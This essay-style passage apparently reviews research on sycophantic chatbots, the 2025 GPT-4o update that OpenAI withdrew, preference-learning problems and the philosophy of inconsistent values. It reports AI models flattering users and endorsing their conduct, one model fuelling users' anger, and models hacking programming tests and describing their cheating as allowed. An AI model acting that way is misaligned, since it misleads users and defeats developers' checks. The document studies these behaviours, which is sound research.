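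OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. This update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

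Some made-up numbers show how that could happen without anyone deciding to reward flattery. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' thumbs give them 5 and 9. If the thumbs have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the totals are

honest: 8 − 3w

flattering: 6 + 3w

The honest answer scores higher when w is below a third. It wins by 7.1 to 6.9 when w is 0.3 and loses by 6.8 to 7.2 when w is 0.4. A small change in w can therefore reverse what the model learns.

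The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's, and that group seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were mostly worried about its tone. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could block a release. It gave the users' reactions more weight than the testers' concerns and released the update on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday the 27th it had decided the model was behaving badly. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

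Three measures of what people wanted gave different results. Users' ratings favoured the update, expert testers had doubts, and OpenAI withdrew it after a few days of wide use. The withdrawal isn't necessarily the users' verdict, because OpenAI made that decision partly by reference to its own written principles, and it doesn't report how many people who had liked the update later changed their minds. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That will reduce flattery only if people who enjoy it now are less satisfied with it later.

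Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft manager, claimed that developers deliberately trained flattery into AI models after users reacted badly to honest assessments of their personalities, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*.

### How often do chatbots take the user's side?

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) tested 11 language models on three kinds of message: about 3,000 requests for personal advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. In all 2,000 forum posts, the community had decided that the poster was in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed what the user had done in 51% of the forum posts and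 47% of the statements about potentially harmful acts.

The paper's headline figure is that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The gap is in percentage points. On the requests for advice, humans affirmed the user's actions 39% of the time and the models averaged about 87%, a gap of 48 points. A relative increase of 49% would have put the models at only about 58%. Cheng and colleagues don't explain where the 49 comes from, though the figures for the advice requests, forum posts and harmful statements (48, 51 and 47) average to 49 after rounding. If that is the source, the average is slightly odd, because the researchers chose the forum posts so that the human rate would be zero, and they had no human replies to the harmful statements.

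These percentages also leave out answers that took no clear position, which were the majority. An earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), includes them. Of all the human replies to the requests for advice, 12% explicitly approved of what the person had done and 19% explicitly disapproved. GPT-4o explicitly approved in 19% of its replies and disapproved in 2%. It approved somewhat more often than people did, but the bigger difference is that it almost never disapproved.

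The human replies came from strangers on the internet and professional advice columnists, who may be unusually blunt. Meng (2026) questioned the study's methods in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to *Science*. Simanaitis (2026), in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, quotes Meng's point that people are likely to be sycophantic too. Someone who tells their sister about a row at work will probably hear that they were right. Cheng and colleagues replied, under the same title as Meng's letter, that no single human baseline is perfect, since people use one chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They had compared the models with strangers because many users expect a chatbot to be neutral. That is reasonable, but it means that the amount of excess agreement depends on what the user thought they were talking to.

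### Hearing that you were right

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were in the wrong. In one scenario, a man tells his family at Christmas, at his brother's house, that his wife is pregnant, three weeks after his brother's wife had a miscarriage. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight rounds. The table shows the difference between people who got the flattering AI and people who got the critical one, in points on a seven-point scale.

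| Experiment | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattering ones. But people rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted the flattering AI more, and were about 13% more willing to use it again. Neither a warm tone nor the authorship label changed flattery's effect on their judgment, although people trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it.

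In the live chats, however, the researchers instructed one version of the AI to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unjustified and morally unacceptable, whatever the user had done. The experiment therefore can't show whether flattery made people less willing to apologise or criticism made them more willing. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and explain that people often took neutral replies as agreement. The preference for the flattering AI is also less surprising given that the alternative condemned everyone.

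### Three weeks of feeling understood

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people. The longest study split 1,364 people between a flattering AI, a neutral AI, a challenging AI and no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations with it over three weeks about questionable choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

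Compared with people who used the neutral AI, people who used the flattering one felt more understood by it, found the conversations more helpful, and felt better afterwards. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to ask the AI for personal advice as their friends and family. They were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70, though they spent just as much time with other people.

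In another of the five studies, 500 people chatted briefly with each of the three AIs, without knowing which was which, and chose one to continue with. A small majority (54.6%) chose the flattering AI, compared with the third expected by chance. They were more likely than the others to say their chosen AI had understood them best, but no more likely to say its advice was the most useful. People who chose the challenging AI were more likely to mention objective advice.

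The harm also looks smaller when the flattering AI is compared with a neutral one. In an additional study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one conversation with the flattering AI didn't make people blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral AI did. Blaming someone is different from refusing to apologise to them, so this doesn't contradict Cheng and colleagues, but it suggests that the critical AI caused some of the difference that Cheng and colleagues found.

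### When a flattering chatbot gives good advice

An ordinary chatbot gives information as well as flattery, and the information may matter more. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave about 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger, how to invest some money and how much tax a person owes. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided without help or first talked to a chatbot for about three minutes.

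The chatbot was sycophantic. About 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's initial leaning, and it was more flattering than critical in all 30 tasks. Without a chatbot, the choices of people who leaned high and people who leaned low were 1.03 standard deviations apart. The chatbot moved the high group down by 0.113 and the low group up by 0.103, which closed about a fifth of the gap. If flattery pushed people further in the direction they already favoured, the gap should have grown, as 82% of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted.

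The chatbot also made people more accurate on tasks with a correct answer, reducing their errors by 0.12 standard deviations. It is harder to say that their judgment improved on tasks without one, because persuading someone to send a stranger half of their $3 isn't an improvement if they have good reasons to send it all.

Conlon and Schwardmann also tested a version instructed to help participants feel confident in the way they were leaning. The share of its considerations that supported their leaning rose to 77%, and the gap between the groups was about as wide as with no chatbot. Participants found this version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and there was weaker evidence that they were less keen to use it again. Ibrahim and colleagues' neutral AI was probably less affirming than an ordinary chatbot, because a second step removed validating language from its replies.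 The two results are consistent if people like roughly as much flattery as chatbots already give them and dislike much more or much less.

Flattering replies may do more damage through what they leave out than through the compliments themselves. Across Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, the balance of arguments best predicted the effect on people's decisions, and flattering language predicted it worst. Cheng and colleagues found that their flattering AI was much less likely to bring up the other person's point of view.

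### Four explanations

Suppose the novelist with the weak ending tries several chatbots and settles on the one that praises the manuscript highly. This choice has at least four possible explanations, and they predict different things about what the novelist would do after learning that the chatbot praises nearly every manuscript.

| Explanation | On learning this, the novelist would... | A week later, the novelist would... |
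|---|---|---|
| They want praise against their better judgment | often keep using it | wish they hadn't |
| They lacked information | switch to a franker chatbot | be glad that someone told them |
| They value being understood | stay, unless a franker chatbot understood them as well | stand by their choice |
| Researchers disapprove of a reasonable choice | change very little | stand by it and deny that it did any harm |

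More than one of these could be true, even of the same person.

### Wanting praise and wishing you didn't

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people are distinctive in having second-order desires, or desires about their own desires. Frankfurt's best-known example is an addict who wants a drug, wants not to want it, and takes it anyway. The novelist could be in a milder version of this position, enjoying the praise while wishing they preferred criticism.

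Weakness of will is slightly different. It is usually defined as doing one thing while judging that something else would be better. The novelist shows it if they think they ought to ask an honest friend and then open the chatbot instead. But they might also dislike their craving for praise and still judge, on the evening after a rejection letter, that praise is what they need, in which case opening the chatbot would not be weakness of will.

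If either conflict is common, a developer who trains on thumbs-up ratings is serving people's cravings over their own judgment. This is probably the most popular explanation, and it fits what many people say about junk food and social media. But the direct evidence is thin. None of these experiments asked participants whether they approved of their own preference. The Decoder mentions an Anthropic analysis of 1.5 million conversations, in which users *initially* rated some harmful conversations positively. They may have regretted those conversations later, but that regret could equally have come from learning something new.

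Ibrahim and colleagues found that people considered emotional support much more important when it came from someone close to them than when it came from an AI. This doesn't mean that they disapproved of getting it from an AI, because people can welcome such support even if they don't go to an AI for it.

Someone who picks a flattering AI may want flattery, or may want honesty and have chosen badly, so we can't tell from the choice alone whether it conflicts with what the person wants.

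### What the users didn't know

Perhaps people prefer the flattering AI because they don't realise it is flattering them. The 2025 version of Cheng and colleagues' paper suggests that preferences may change once people can see the flattery, much as people lose trust in a friend whose compliments turn out to be insincere. Some of their results are consistent with this explanation. Participants who thought their adviser was more objective were more strongly affected by flattery, and some described the flattering AI as fair or honest.

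Each of those participants saw only one AI, so they had nothing to compare it with. Ibrahim and colleagues' participants compared three, and most still chose the flattering one. But they knew the three only as Models A, B and C, and nobody had told them that one would agree with almost anything. After the live chats, Cheng and colleagues told each person which kind of AI they had talked to, but they had already collected the ratings. Asking people to rate the AI again at that point would have tested this explanation with little extra effort.

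Vague warnings probably wouldn't help much. Telling people that an AI had written the reply didn't protect them, and Conlon and Schwardmann found no difference in the chatbot's effect between participants who named flattery as a drawback of AI and those who didn't. You have a reason to ignore a compliment only if you know that this particular reply would have been the same had you behaved terribly, and a general warning that chatbots flatter people doesn't tell you that.

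### Is it good to feel understood?

The wish to be understood has the most direct support of the four, because people gave it as their reason. If they were right about themselves, what they wanted may not be foolish, since most people want to be understood by someone and don't usually see this as a weakness.

People who felt understood by the flattering AI may have been mistaken. Ibrahim and colleagues' AI was instructed to support the user's views and kept no memory of earlier conversations, yet people felt more understood by it as the weeks went on. According to research they cite, feeling understood by another person tends to bring wider benefits, including more humility about one's own opinions. Ibrahim and colleagues found no such benefit from the flattering AI compared with the neutral one. The participants were a little like Yudkowsky's imagined mind, which values the feeling of helping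 a friend without caring whether the friend is real, but if asked, they might have cared a great deal whether the AI understood them.

A more cynical possibility is that people enjoy hearing that they are right and describe that pleasure as feeling understood. To test this, researchers would need an AI that shows a detailed grasp of the user's situation and then disagrees with them. The closest test so far is Cheng and colleagues' experiment on tone, where some participants read a critical reply written in the voice of a close friend. The friendly voice did not significantly change how good people thought the reply was or whether they would come back. But a chatty greeting isn't much evidence of understanding, so the cynical explanation is still only a possibility.

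### Who says that apologising is better?

The remaining explanation is that the conflict comes from the researchers' own values. Cheng and colleagues treat it as a good outcome when people apologise, try to put things right or want to change something about themselves. Stanford (2026) quotes Cheng's worry that AI advice gives people no "tough love" and that they will lose the skills to handle difficult social situations. These are views about how to live, though many people would share them.

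For the imagined quarrels, the researchers could point to a crowd that had judged the person to be in the wrong. But for the live chats they sought out ambiguous conflicts, in which reasonable people could take either side. One example is someone who didn't invite a sibling to a party because they wanted to keep it small. If that person did nothing wrong, they are right to see no need to change, and the damage came from the AI that condemned them.

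Even so, part of the problem would remain under a different view of apologies. Cheng and colleagues assigned people to the two AIs at random, so the two groups should have been about equally to blame for their conflicts. After eight rounds of conversation, one group was a full point more convinced of being right than the other. Whatever the correct average was, at least one group must have missed it by half a point or more. People who reject the researchers' opinions about apologies may still not want their view of a quarrel to depend on which chatbot they happened to get.

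OpenAI reports that the updated GPT-4o model fuelled users' anger and urged them to act on impulse. Few people would defend that as a reasonable service, so this case is even harder to dismiss as a matter of the researchers' taste.

### How to tell the explanations apart

The best explanation so far is that people choose the flattering AI because they want to be understood. The choice looks so harmful partly because of the standards researchers judge it by. It is plausible that people choose flattery because they lack information, but this is almost untested. Weakness of will has the least evidence, mainly because the researchers in these studies didn't look for it.

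Researchers could do better with a fairly simple experiment. They could tell people exactly how each chatbot behaves, ask them on Sunday to choose how frank theirs should be for the coming week, and let them change the setting at any time. Someone who had preferred flattery only because they lacked information would choose frankness and rarely change it. Someone who saw nothing wrong with flattery would choose praise and keep it. Someone with a weak will would choose frankness on Sunday, switch to praise on a bad night, and switch back the next morning. The hardest person to interpret would make the same switches but say, when asked, that each setting had been right at the time.

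## Does what people want depend on who acts and in what situation?

Someone who wants frank criticism one day but praise after a rejection letter may have a steady preference that takes the situation into account, even though their choices look inconsistent. To find out whether they do, an observer has to know what the person thinks changed between the two choices.

### The last apple

The economist Amartya Sen gave the example of a dinner guest who takes nothing from the fruit basket when only one apple is left, but takes an apple when there are two. Bossert and Suzumura (2008) quote the example in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* and note that it violates most of the standard conditions for consistent choice. Roughly, these conditions require that adding an option not make anyone switch between two options they already had. The guest likes apples in both cases, but she also thinks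 it's rude to take the last one.

In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but stays home on hearing that the host is also offering cocaine. They change their mind because the second offer has taught them something about the host and changed what accepting the tea would mean, not because a rule of politeness forbids it.

Sen concludes in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's aims, values or norms.

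This is a problem for a preference model, which is fitted only to choices. Suppose a model is fitted to equal numbers of the guest's choices from the two baskets, with the options labelled just "apple" and "nothing". It fits the data best by giving both options the same score. It then gives each option a 50% chance every time, although anyone who can see the basket can predict exactly what the guest will do.

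Preference models for chatbots usually do better than this because they take the user's message as input along with the answer, so they can learn that a reply suits one request and not another. They do worse when a reply's suitability depends on something that isn't in the text.

### When the model can't see why raters differ

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's ratings but that the preference model never receives, such as who the rater is, what day it is, or how the rater understood the instructions.

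Their example is a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. Most are well off and would rather read about something else, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. This slightly improves the service for most students but seriously harms those who need the money.

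Some numbers show how this happens. Suppose that switching from answer B to answer A benefits 60% of users by 1 point each and costs the other 40% 10 points each. If everyone picks the answer that is better for them, A wins 60% of the comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives it a score about 0.41 higher than B's. But the average effect of switching to A is

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4.

If the 40% lost only 0.1 points each, the comparisons would be the same, but the average effect would be +0.56. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method using only comparisons can always rank answers by their average benefit, even with unlimited data. Ordinary preference learning does rank them correctly under some conditions, such as when the hidden differences are random and affect every answer in the same way.

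They also prove that if raters compare every pair of options equally often, the preference model instead ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. So a developer who fits one reward to many people's ratings is using a voting rule to combine their preferences, probably without meaning to.

Borda count can produce a version of the apple problem. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

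| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

With only A and B in the data, A comes first. Adding C, which nobody prefers to B, puts B first, although no rater has changed their mind. (This doesn't require a voting cycle, since majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and A to C.) The new result isn't necessarily worse, because the developer has learned that the 40% dislike A enough to rank it below C, which hints at how much they stand to lose. But the winner now depends on which answers the developer included.

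The raters could also manipulate the result. If the 60% falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and C's would rise to only 50%, so A would win again. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can have an incentive to misreport their preferences whenever a developer pools their answers.

Everyone in these examples has clear and consistent values, and each student knows whether the grant information is useful to them. The problem comes from discarding the information about who was answering, and a company could fix much of it by asking about family income. The −3.4 figure assumes that one person's loss and another's gain can be measured on the same scale, which someone might reject. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn against giving too much weight to whoever has the most extreme preferences. A fix that gives more weight to stronger preferences would reward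 people for exaggerating.

### A test on real ratings

To see whether hidden context shows up in practice, Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public set of chatbot ratings from Anthropic. Raters had picked the more helpful and honest answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. A model trained on all the comparisons together is not given the criterion each rater used.

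The researchers trained preference models that give each answer a range of scores instead of a single score, and calculated how much of the variation in scores came from the answers themselves. With one type of model, the share was 0.89 for the helpfulness ratings alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness ratings alone, and 0.53 for the two combined. We would expect the lower combined share if raters judging helpfulness scored a refusal to explain how to pick a lock low and raters judging harm scored it high.

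This affected safety. The researchers tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

| Ratings used for training | Preferred the harmful answer | Matched raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
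| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, cautious scoring | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious version scores each answer by a value near the bottom of its range, so an answer that some raters would hate scores low even if others would love it. This roughly halved the failures, even though the model never learned which raters had answered which question.

The measure is less useful as evidence about values in general, because Siththaranjan and colleagues also count careless mistakes as hidden context. A low share could mean that raters want different things or that they were tired. The cause is clear in this dataset only because we know the two halves came from different instructions.

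### The repairman, the robot and the engineers

Steady preferences can look inconsistent when a fact about the rater is missing. People might also judge the same act differently depending on who does it. If so, an AI system that copied what people want from each other would learn the wrong thing about what they want from it.

*The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026) tested this with 1,002 American adults. In its scenario, a mine train with no brakes is about to hit a wall and kill the four miners on board. Someone at the scene can divert it onto a side rail, where it will kill one miner instead. Each participant read one of four versions and said whether diverting the train was permissible and whether it should happen. Those who read the last version judged engineers' decision to program a robot to divert the train.

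| Who participants judged | Permissible | Should do it |
|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A repair robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| The same robot, with a mention that engineers programmed it | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers who program it | 62.9% | 65.3% |

The repairman and the robot got similar approval (73.1% and 78.7%), and the difference could easily be chance. Mentioning the engineers lowered approval by about 10 points compared with the plain robot. The differences among the four groups are statistically significant overall, but some of the individual comparisons are weak. On whether the train should be diverted, for instance, the difference between the repairman and the engineers narrowly misses significance at the 5% level (p = 0.058), and the difference between the repairman and the programmed robot is far from significant (p = 0.233). Most people approved of diverting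 the train in every version.

Chen and Xie conclude that value alignment has at least three possible targets: how a person should act, how an AI system should act, and how a designer should program it to act. They suggest two reasons why designers might face stricter standards. People who would accept a single tragic exception may still object to programming a robot to make it, because that turns the exception into a policy for every future case. Or people may object to leaving such decisions to a machine at all. Some of the written explanations support the second reason. Objections to robots making moral decisions were a main or secondary theme for 12.4% of those who judged the programmed robot, compared with 7.6% of those who judged the plain robot.

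The first reason would justify treating the engineers differently, because writing a rule in an office and pulling a lever in an emergency are different acts. It is harder to justify treating the two robots differently. Every repair robot has a programmer, so the second and third versions describe the same event, except that one mentions a fact participants could have worked out. The distinction was an effect of wording if people would drop it after seeing both versions side by side, but it is a real problem for designers if people would keep it. Chen and Xie can't tell which is true, because each participant saw only one version.

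Other studies suggest that who acts does matter, but the direction of the effect varies. Chen and Xie cite research by Kneer and Viehoff in which people were more likely to want fairness put ahead of the greatest total benefit when an AI, rather than a human, was allocating scarce resources. They also cite research finding that people blame robots more than humans for failing to act in dilemmas like the mine train. By contrast, *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) cites an earlier finding that people blamed a system less than a human or a company for making the same decision.

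Whether people want an AI to act may depend as much on the task as on the AI itself. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) reports an experiment with 302 people, whose average preference for an AI was 46.9 when the task was to check that others followed moral rules and 34.5 when it was to make the moral decision. When the task was checking, 35% mentioned that an AI has no ulterior motives and 33% that each moral situation is unique, compared with 18% and 52% when the task was deciding. Findings like these help explain why some researchers want AI systems to learn the norms of particular social roles.

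### When someone asks for the hack

Permission can change whether an act counts as cheating, even when everything else stays the same. A program that passes one test and fails on every other input is a cheat if the user wanted working software, but it is good work if the user asked for exactly that program, perhaps to show students what a bad solution looks like.

This difference also affects what a model learns in training. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to imitate solutions to programming problems. Every solution was a hack that gave the right answer only for the visible test. The model learned to hack when trained in the ordinary way. The researchers then added a request to each training problem, such as to write code that works only on the provided test. After training, they removed the request and gave the model new problems.

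The model now hacked less and solved more problems correctly. With two of the four requests tested, it did better than before training, presumably because it had learned correct syntax and the habit of following instructions from the same bad solutions. Adding an irrelevant instruction, such as not to write in the language C#, worked much worse, so the content of the request mattered.

Wichers and colleagues tried the same thing with sycophancy. They trained another small model on maths problems in which the user always suggested the correct answer and the responses praised the user and agreed. The model learned to agree with users even when they were wrong. Telling it during training to behave as if the user's solution was correct reduced this false agreement. But changing "behave" to "respond" made the instruction far less effective, and most instructions to praise the user reduced the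 praise but not the false agreement.

These experiments used imitation and an explicit request. An Anthropic study from November 2025 tested the effect of permission in reinforcement learning, where the model finds the hacks for itself. It found that telling the model that hacking was allowed greatly reduced the spread of bad behaviour to other settings, even though the model kept hacking.

Two explanations fit much of the evidence. One is that a model that hacks without permission learns that it is the kind of system that cheats, while a model with permission learns only to follow instructions. The other is that if a request already makes the model hack, training has little left to change, so the model's ordinary behaviour stays as it was. Consistent with the second explanation, Wichers and colleagues found that requests that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training generally worked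 better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the settings they tested. But in a fifth setting, none of the requests drew out any hacking before training, and they still worked.

The method has limits. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reports that the bad behaviour can still appear under unrelated prompts and that the added request can make it harder for the model to learn the behaviour developers want. It proposes including a few clean examples in different contexts to show the model that the good behaviour should continue without the bad.

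These experiments are evidence against recording acts without their circumstances. The same code can teach a model different things depending on whether anyone asked for it, and a dataset that omits the request doesn't capture that difference. The experiments measure models, so they aren't direct evidence about human values. Nearly everyone agrees that permission matters in this example, though, and a developer can write that down in one sentence.

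### Can a reason change sides?

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy thinks reasons in general vary like this. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Moral Particularism*, he defends the view that moral thinking doesn't depend on having a suitable supply of principles. His main argument is that a fact that counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing in another, or even count against it. The illegality of an act is usually a reason to avoid it, but it can be a reason to go ahead if the point is to protest against the law. Wiping the sweat from someone's forehead is considerate, but that is no reason to do it for a torturer at work.

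Dancy claims that in the torturer's case, the act's being considerate is no reason at all to help, not even a small one outweighed by a bigger one. If he is right, a designer can't give consideration, honesty or brevity a fixed number of points and add up the total.

The usual reply is to include the context in the reason. A promise to do something immoral may give you no reason to act, so the reason must be that you promised *and* the act isn't immoral. To rule out forced promises, the reason must also include the fact that nobody forced you. Dancy answers that there is no obvious point at which to stop adding conditions, and that the expanded reason includes facts that aren't themselves reasons. If you promised to help a friend move house, your promise counts in favour of helping. The fact that nobody forced you only allows the promise to count, and it would be odd to give it as part of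 your reason for turning up.

That distinction seems correct, but someone building an AI system may not need it. A designer wants to know when a promise counts, and a rule with exceptions can specify that whether or not the exceptions are themselves reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) similarly argues, in support of principles, that reasons can change from case to case and still follow a pattern. Kant arguably thought that making someone happy counts in favour of an act only when the act is consistent with the moral law. This is a principle, and it describes a reason that applies only in some cases.

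Particularism is also a bigger problem for rules that people write than for systems that learn from cases. Dancy compares moral experience to knowing the word "and", which people use correctly in many different ways without relying on a single definition. A language model presumably also learns to use "and" without a single definition. If it can also learn which circumstances make a consideration count, people don't have to list those circumstances.

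### What a fuller description costs

Writing the context into the description therefore answers much of Dancy's challenge, but it requires more data. Suppose that 20 yes-or-no facts can affect whether an act is acceptable, such as whether the user gave permission and whether a file is the only copy. These facts can combine in 2²⁰ ways, or about a million. If each combination might need its own verdict, a developer would need ratings for all of them. If instead each fact has a fixed effect and facts interact only in pairs, there are only 210 effects to learn, 20 for the individual facts and 190 for the pairs.

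How much past ratings help with new cases depends on how regular people's judgments are. Some philosophers argue that they must be fairly regular, because otherwise nobody could learn to handle new cases as well as sensible people do. Others reply that sensible people aren't that reliable in very unfamiliar cases. Either way, a description can become so detailed that the same reason rarely comes up twice, and then past ratings help little.

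Judging case by case has another drawback, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls special pleading. People tend to decide that their own situation is an exception, and principles they adopted beforehand can make that harder to do. Dancy advises looking again at the case as hard as one can. Relying on this seems optimistic for people, and perhaps for AI systems too, since the models' outputs in AISI's tests often described their cheating as having been allowed.

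The other drawback is that a flexible enough description can fit any behaviour. If taking an apple from a basket of one and taking an apple from a basket of two are different outcomes, then no pair of choices the guest made from those baskets could conflict. The description therefore can't be used to predict what she will do with the next basket.

Bossert and Suzumura show how to avoid this by stating the norm separately. They list which options the norm rules out in each situation, then require the person to choose something at least as good as everything that remains. With a norm against taking the last apple, the guest's choices fit a plain preference for apples over nothing. Her choices could still contradict the theory, for instance if she took nothing from a basket of two apples but took one from a basket of three (assuming that one apple is as good as another).

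But their method permits any list of forbidden options. An observer could write the list afterwards and forbid everything the guest had turned down, which would make any choices fit. A norm explains her choices only if there is evidence for it besides those choices. For example, if the guest was being polite, we would expect her to leave the last pear too.

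## Do human values contradict each other?

A dinner guest who takes an apple from a basket of two but leaves the last one isn't contradicting herself, because her manners explain both choices. Other mismatches are harder to explain away. People who say that human values contradict each other usually mean one of four things:

- Different people want different things.
- A person wants different things at different times.
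- A person's answer depends on how somebody asks the question.
- A person holds two values at once, and no available option satisfies both.

These can all look the same in a preference dataset. Some comparisons favour answer A, others favour answer B, and the preference model gives the two similar scores.

### Three raters going in a circle

Suppose three raters rank three chatbot answers.

| Rater | Best | Middle | Worst |
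|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

When three raters each rank A, B and C consistently, their combined votes can still form a cycle in which two raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

When preferences among three answers form a circle (A over B, B over C, and C over A), the Bradley–Terry formula fits them best by giving all three answers the same score, although no rater thinks any two are equally good.

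A developer could drop the scores and hold a knockout vote instead, but then the order of the votes decides the winner. If A meets B first, A wins that vote and then loses to C. Starting with B against C makes A the overall winner, and starting with C against A makes B the overall winner.

Cycles may not be very common. If three people ranked three answers at random, they would produce a cycle only about 6% of the time (12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings). But the example shows how a group's preferences can be circular even when no individual member's values are.

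The totals can't show whether the individual raters were consistent. Suppose two raters each prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, while a third has the opposite preference in every pair. The vote on each pair again splits two to one, but now all three raters have circular preferences. To tell these cases apart, a developer has to record which rater gave each answer.

### Changing your mind

A novelist who wanted harsh criticism at 25 and wants gentle encouragement at 60 is no more inconsistent than someone who likes coffee in the morning and wine in the evening. The two wishes become a problem when somebody has to act on both.

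In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals who will one day inherit a great deal of land. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants, which he can cancel only with his wife's consent. He then makes her promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. Years later he does, and asks for her consent.

An AI assistant could end up in the wife's position. A user might tell it in January never to help them write to their ex, then ask for that help in March. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* lists this as a weakness of using preferences as the target, because it is unclear what alignment with a person means once their preferences have changed. Each wish may have been coherent when the user expressed it, but the assistant lacks a rule for which one has authority, and the user may never have thought about that.

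### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

People can also give conflicting answers within an hour. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed 173 students pairs of imaginary bets with roughly the same average payoff. One pair was:

- a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

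The students first said which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Anyone who prefers the safer bet should presumably want more money for it. But 127 of the students (73%) set a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one. The opposite mismatch was rare, and 83% of students never showed it.

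Random mistakes don't explain this. Lichtenstein and Slovic tried to fit a model in which people truly prefer the safer bet with probability p and sometimes make mistakes when choosing or pricing. To match the results, p(1 − p) would have to be 0.295, but it can't exceed 0.25.

Their explanation is that people carry out the two tasks differently. Someone pricing a bet starts with the amount they could win and adjusts it downwards, usually by too little, whereas someone choosing between two bets has no such starting point. A second experiment with 49 pairs supports this. Differences in how much people could lose affected only their choices, and differences in how much they could win affected only their prices.

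The researchers also ran a careful version with 14 students, who played the bets for real money. Eleven still reversed at least some of the time, and the researchers then tried to talk them out of it. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, two refused to change anything, and three changed only after the interviewer showed them a "money pump", a series of trades that would take their money without their ever playing a bet.

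One interview transcript shows how the pump works. The student had priced the riskier bet at 550 points and the safer one at 400, but preferred to play the safer one. Lichtenstein proposed to sell the student the riskier bet for 550, swap it for the safer bet, and buy the safer bet back for 401. The student would end up with neither bet and 149 fewer points, and Lichtenstein could start again. The student saw the problem at once and laughed, but still couldn't honestly say that they preferred the riskier bet or that it was worth less than 400 points.

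Part of this looks like an arithmetic mistake. The chance of winning was roughly a third, so the student defended the price of 550 as about a third of the 1,600-point prize. But the student left out the 25 in 36 chance of losing 150 points. With that included, the bet's average payoff is only about 385 points.

### Does the contradiction survive better experiments?

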